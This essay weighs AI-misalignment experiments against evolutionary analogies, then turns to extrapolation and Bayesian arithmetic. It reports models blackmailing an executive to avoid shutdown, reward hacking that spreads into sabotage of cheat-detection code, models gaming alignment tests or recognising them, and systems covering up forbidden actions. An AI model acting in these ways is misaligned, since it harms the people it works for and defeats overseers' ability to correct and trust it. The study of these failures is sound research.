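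Bayes' theorem shows how quickly direct evidence can outweigh someone's initial beliefs. Suppose someone is 90% confident that a war has had fewer than a million casualties, then reads hospital and burial records that are 100 times as likely if it has had more. The odds of fewer than a million fall from 9 to 1 to 9 to 100, which is a probability of about 8%. Someone who started at 80% ends up at about 4%, so the gap between the two people shrinks from ten percentage points to about four.

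If the argument is right, experiments should replace analogies in debates about whether today's AI systems pursue their developers' goals. This applies to alarming analogies, such as humans using contraception even though evolution selected for reproduction, and to reassuring ones, such as friendly dogs and corporations that humanity has survived. It doesn't follow that AI is safe, because the experiments could give more cause for concern than the analogies do.

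One commenter on the post falls back on the abstract argument that success in training doesn't settle how a system will behave elsewhere. On this argument, nobody can confidently predict the behaviour "without studying it further and collecting more information", which is a reason to run experiments rather than an alternative to them.

### Agents that learned the wrong goal

The earliest direct tests closely resembled Hubinger and colleagues' maze with red doors. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character jumps over obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully but ran past the coin to the right-hand end.

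In another of their games, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and every chest needed a key. The training levels had more chests than keys, so every key was useful. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent kept collecting keys it had no use for. This resembles the human taste for sugar, which persists even though it is no longer needed.

Rohin Shah and colleagues at DeepMind added examples the same year. One agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the correct order by following an expert. When they replaced the expert with a partner that chose the wrong order, the agent followed the partner anyway and lost points. They also showed a language model algebra problems in which it had to ask for the value of an unknown. When they gave it a sum with no unknowns, the model still asked a needless question.

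These experiments show that a neural network can learn the wrong goal, so since 2022 nobody has needed the analogy with human evolution to establish that. They don't show how often it happens, because the researchers deliberately designed training that left the goal ambiguous. Langosco and colleagues also found that moving the coin in a small share of the training levels made the failure much rarer. This supports the explanation that a network can keep a wrong goal when nothing in training distinguishes it from the intended one.

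### Training that carries over to new situations

Language models allow more realistic tests. In one, a model that handles a company's email reads messages showing that an executive is about to shut it down and is having an affair. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that models from several developers sometimes resorted to blackmail in such fictional scenarios. Researchers call such a test a honeypot because it offers the model a tempting way to reach its goal by doing something wrong.

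Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried to train this behaviour out of older Claude models. They began with the obvious method, which was to show the model thousands of similar temptations and an assistant that didn't give in. In a second version, the assistant also explained its ethical reasons. In a third, the assistant faced no temptation at all but advised a person who did. The results for Claude Sonnet 4, averaged over honeypots about blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime, were as follows (a token is a word or part of a word):

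| Extra training | Amount of text | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 22% |
| Resisting similar temptations | about 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Resisting them and giving ethical reasons | about 30 million tokens | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advising people on their own dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

Training on the advice worked as well as the best test-like training and used one twenty-eighth of the text, although the advice looked much less like the test. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Kutasov and colleagues first had a Claude model rewrite each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should act and why. Without this step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%.

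Training on test-like cases improved scores on the honeypots but not on separate automated audits that covered a broader range of misconduct. Anthropic had used this kind of training for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. But in situations far from its training, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not received that training.

Kutasov and colleagues think the original failures occurred because nearly all of the earlier safety training consisted of conversations, with no examples of a model using software tools to act on its own. In their view, the model in that situation relied on what it had learned from human writing, including science fiction about treacherous machines. In one test, it misbehaved considerably more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. In another experiment, training on documents about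 the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AI systems cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. In further experiments, the benefit of training on the constitution lasted through later reinforcement learning.

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about different sets of principles, then gave them identical alignment training. The models could end up with different values. This supports the claim that examples of good behaviour don't by themselves determine what a model learns from them. It also shows that developers can influence what a model learns from those examples through the documents they train it on beforehand.

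Some of the evidence from Anthropic is discouraging. In December 2026, seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reported that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Lindsey, who belongs to the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models, writes that efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Both accounts can be true, because Kutasov and colleagues searched through many datasets for the ones that worked best and judged them on a limited set of tests. They say they can't rule out harmful behaviour in scenarios they didn't test. Lindsey also mentions failures outside the laboratory, in which Claude and other systems attacked real people's computers or tried to cover up forbidden actions.

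### Misbehaviour that spreads

Bad training can also carry over. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task, for example by making a program quit early so that the grader counts it as a pass. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents describing such tricks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks that they knew it could cheat on.

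As the model learned to cheat, it also started to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. It reasoned about harmful goals and agreed to cooperate with imaginary hackers. When the researchers asked it to work on code from their own project, including a tool for detecting cheats, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Ordinary safety training on conversations made it behave well in them, but it still misbehaved in many tasks where it acted on its own.

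The researchers then changed only the instructions, telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. It cheated just as much, but the other misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90%. So the same rewarded actions had very different effects depending on what the model had reason to think they meant.

Jan Betley and colleagues had reported a similar pattern earlier in 2025. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave malicious answers to a set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time, and sometimes recommended that AI enslave humanity. The malicious answers did not appear when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class.

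### Which results fit the evolution argument

Experiments support the claim that success in training can conceal a different goal. The CoinRun agent did very well until the coin moved, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did well on honeypots but worse elsewhere. The training on test-like cases also fits Bensinger's claim that developers' repairs tend to hide a problem without removing its cause.

The evolution argument doesn't fit the training on advice, which improved behaviour in situations quite unlike the examples. The models' failures also don't look much like the human taste for sucralose or Oreos. A model that learned to cheat behaved like a villain, a character that human writing describes in great detail, rather than pursuing something no human had ever wanted. This is still dangerous, but the danger differs from the one the evolution argument predicts and suggests different remedies. Stranger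 goals might appear in systems whose abilities come more from reinforcement learning and less from human text, so their absence so far is only weak evidence about later systems.

The experiments also help to separate two explanations of why humans don't value genetic fitness. If the cause was that our drives came before we could understand fitness, a model that understood its developers' wishes early on should have been much safer. Some of the Claude models committed blackmail even though they knew it was wrong, so understanding isn't sufficient. It does help, though, since explaining the reasons for good behaviour worked far better than only showing the behaviour. Our ancestors could not have received such explanations through natural selection.

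The same starting model can misbehave in 15% of tests or 1%, depending on which examples developers add to its training. It is therefore no longer reasonable to think that neural networks either all stray from their training objective or never do. A single precedent has the most influence on someone who starts by assuming this about all optimised minds. Because outcomes vary so much with the details of training, one case from biology is only weak evidence about any particular network.

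### Today's models as a source case

An obvious reply is that the war comparison works because people are observing the war whose casualties they want to estimate, but those who fear a superintelligent AI system are not observing one. Today's models are only another source case, and a much more capable system would differ from them in its abilities and in the options open to it.

Evan Hubinger, who led the work on mesa-optimisers and now works at Anthropic, holds roughly this view. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), he says most current language models are "pretty well aligned". He would probably choose the considered values of Claude 3 Opus over those of an average human, though he thinks it would be close. He remains very worried about future systems.

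The companies' own risk assessments have to extrapolate in this way. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues, partly from the company's experience with earlier models, that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely in its newest ones. The report lists as a limitation that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models get larger. Anthropic's risk assessment of Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) made a similar qualification, clarifying that some of its statements about risk covered only failures like those already found in that model, not every future alignment risk.

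METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined the August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, thought Anthropic was probably right to call the risk of catastrophe low as of July. But their main reason was that the models' abilities were limited, not that safeguards or alignment training had worked. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it removed nothing.

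Their reason for agreeing greatly affects what we can infer about later systems. A model that is too weak to cause a catastrophe won't cause one whether or not it is aligned, so the absence of a catastrophe doesn't change the odds that it is aligned. If alignment training had been the main reason for the low risk, the same record would have been much more reassuring about stronger models.

Any safety that comes from the models' limited capabilities may not last long, either. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) also agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the early-warning threshold for automated research and development.

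Tests of behaviour avoid part of this problem, because a weak model can still attempt blackmail in a fictional office. But training may teach a model to pass the tests. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has simply taught models to game the alignment benchmarks. This worry is realistic, because one kind of training lowered the honeypot score without improving conduct elsewhere. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes a combination of fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits in which someone looks for failures. It also discusses whether test results hold outside the test and whether models can recognise that they are being tested. Using several methods helps, but all of them examine only models that already exist.

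So direct evidence completely replaces the analogies when the question is about today's models, but not when it is about superintelligence. How far findings from today's models apply to superintelligence is a problem of extrapolation, which philosophers of science have studied in other fields.

### The extrapolator's circle

Toxicologists test chemicals on animals such as rats because poisoning people would be unethical. But to know that rats are a good model for humans, it seems they must already know how the chemical affects humans, which would make the rat test unnecessary. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this problem the extrapolator's circle in *Across the Boundaries* (2008).

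Steel's solution is to compare the mechanism in the two species at the points where a difference is likely and would matter. Aflatoxin, a poison made by mould on nuts and grain, readily gives rats liver cancer but does little harm to mice, and people could resemble either. The liver first converts aflatoxin into a form that damages DNA, and other enzymes then detoxify it. The conversion is similar in all three species, but mice are much better at the detoxification than rats or humans. Rats are therefore the better guide to aflatoxin's effect on people. Scientists could learn this from human tissue, without causing cancer in people.

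Researchers can do something similar with AI. To test the explanation that a model falls back on human stories when its safety training has a gap, they can, for example, change the AI's name in the honeypot again for each larger model. They can also look for changes at points where a safety method could fail. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A method that worked in earlier systems by reading their reasoning may therefore work less well in later ones.

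Unlike toxicologists, who can test human tissue, AI researchers have no superintelligent system to test. They can compare one model with the next, and have to infer the rest. Suppose a finding has a 90% chance of still holding in each new generation, given that it held in the previous one. After seven generations, the chance that it still holds is $0.9^7$, or about 48%. If researchers can repeat the experiment on each generation, they only have to extrapolate one step at a time, so the uncertainty doesn't build up. This is a strong reason to test often, though testing helps less if a single step is very large. Kutasov and colleagues worked mainly with small and medium-sized Claude models and say they have no systematic evidence about how their methods scale.

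Human evolution does much worse by Steel's standard. Nobody can rerun it with one thing changed, and its mechanism is already known to differ from that of AI training, since selection shaped genomes while training shapes the network itself.

### Sound waves and black holes

Physicists studying black holes face a harder version of this problem. In 1974 Stephen Hawking predicted that black holes give off faint radiation. A black hole with the mass of the Sun would have a temperature of about 60 billionths of a degree above absolute zero, far colder than the radiation that fills space, so physicists have little hope of detecting what it emits.

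In 1981 the physicist William Unruh pointed out that a flowing fluid could imitate a black hole. If the fluid speeds up until it moves faster than sound, sound waves beyond that point can't travel upstream, just as light can't escape from a black hole. The equations have the same form, so Hawking's reasoning predicts that the fluid will give off a faint hiss. In 2016 Jeff Steinhauer reported observing this effect in a cloud of ultracold atoms.

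Radin Dardashti, Karim Thébault and Eric Winsberg argued in 2017 that such an experiment can confirm that black holes radiate. Their argument requires both matching equations and independent reasons to think that the effect is universal, meaning that it doesn't depend on what the medium consists of at very small scales. Hawking's calculation extends to scales where known physics may fail. The theory of sound in a fluid also fails at the scale of atoms, but there are theoretical arguments that the radiation still occurs, and similar arguments may apply to black holes.

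Karen Crowther, Niels Linnemann and Christian Wüthrich replied in *What we cannot learn from analogue experiments* (2021) that this begs the question. The experiment is evidence about black holes only if the equations describe black holes correctly, and that is what is in doubt. Testing more fluids doesn't remove the doubt, because those tests only show how fluids behave.

The objection is correct that the experiment can't establish its own relevance, but someone who already has a reason to give universality a probability between 0 and 1 can still learn from it. The experiment provides evidence about the source, while the arguments for universality determine the relevance weight $r$, the probability that source and target share a regularity.

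A similar claim about AI would be that training shapes behaviour in the same way at every level of ability. Nobody has a theoretical argument for this comparable to the ones about fluids, and there are reasons to doubt it, such as capable models' ability to recognise tests. In other respects, AI researchers are better off than the physicists. Today's models may be direct forerunners of a superintelligent system, built by similar methods from similar data, whereas a cloud of atoms will never become a black hole. Researchers can also study systems of steadily increasing ability, while there is nothing halfway between a fluid and a black hole. The comparison between natural selection and gradient descent has neither of these advantages, and it also lacks the matching equations that fluids and black holes share.

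### Comparing and combining the cases

A simple model shows how today's systems and human evolution compare as evidence. Suppose someone starts with a 50% probability that a future system will seriously stray from what its developers intended. With probability $r$, a source case has the same outcome as the future system, and otherwise its outcome is an unrelated coin toss. A source that strays then multiplies the odds that the future system will stray by

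$$\frac{(1+r)/2}{(1-r)/2} = \frac{1+r}{1-r}.$$

A source that doesn't stray divides the odds by the same factor, which is 1.22 when $r = 0.1$ and 3 when $r = 0.5$.

Assume that humans strayed and that today's models did not, which is kinder to the models than the experiments justify. The weights in this table are guesses, chosen to show how the answer depends on the target:

| Target | $r$ for evolution | $r$ for today's models | Evolution alone | Today's models alone | Both |
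|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next year's model | 0.02 | 0.8 | 51% | 10% | 10% |
| Superintelligence built by similar methods | 0.1 | 0.5 | 55% | 25% | 29% |
| Superintelligence built by unfamiliar methods | 0.1 | 0.2 | 55% | 40% | 45% |

Evolution hardly affects the estimate for next year's model. It matters more in estimates for more distant systems, but mainly because evidence from today's models matters less there. If today's models had strayed too, the combined estimate for a superintelligence built by similar methods would be 79% instead of 29%. It would take six independent precedents with a weight of 0.1 each to outweigh one source with a weight of 0.5. People who want to settle their disagreement should therefore focus on what the experiments found and how far those findings apply to future systems.

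The table treats evolution and today's models as separate sources of information, which may give evolution too much weight. If human evolution is relevant only as an example of how optimisation works in general, and neural networks are the kind of optimised system we care about, then observing the networks makes the human case redundant. But human evolution may also show something that today's models can't yet, such as how a mind's behaviour changes after its options grow enormously. In that case it still provides some separate evidence, and the argument should be about that growth rather than about contraception in general.

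Precedents can also overlap. Suppose three biological cases each have a weight of 0.1, and all of them strayed. If they are independent, they multiply the odds by $1.22^3$, or about 1.8, and raise the probability from 50% to 65%. If they all had the same outcome for a shared reason, such as some feature of animal brains, they count as one case and raise it to only 55%. Someone who thought these two possibilities equally likely before seeing the outcomes should end up at 57%, below the midpoint of 60%, because agreement among all three cases is evidence that they share a cause.

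Experiments on fluids have the same limitation. In 2019 Dardashti, Thébault and Winsberg, with Stephan Hartmann, showed that evidence from different kinds of imitation black hole adds up only to a limit, because every kind relies on the same assumption of universality. Experiments on language models aren't fully independent either. Kutasov and colleagues tested several versions of Claude, all from one company and trained on much the same text, and they warn that other developers may get different results. A repeat by another company would be more informative than another experiment on Claude. The agents in Langosco and colleagues' games are more independent still, but they are also less like the systems people worry about.

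When analogies support different steps of an argument, the probabilities of those steps multiply. Someone might use evolution to argue that an AI system will have stray goals, chimpanzees to argue that its abilities will jump, and corporations to argue that regulators won't keep up. If the predicted disaster needs all three, and each has a 70% probability given the ones before it, the probability of all three is $0.7^3$, or 34%. The whole argument is then less likely than not to hold, even though each step is fairly likely. If tests of alignment training reduced the probability of stray goals from 70% to 20%, the total would fall to about 10%, even with the other two probabilities unchanged.
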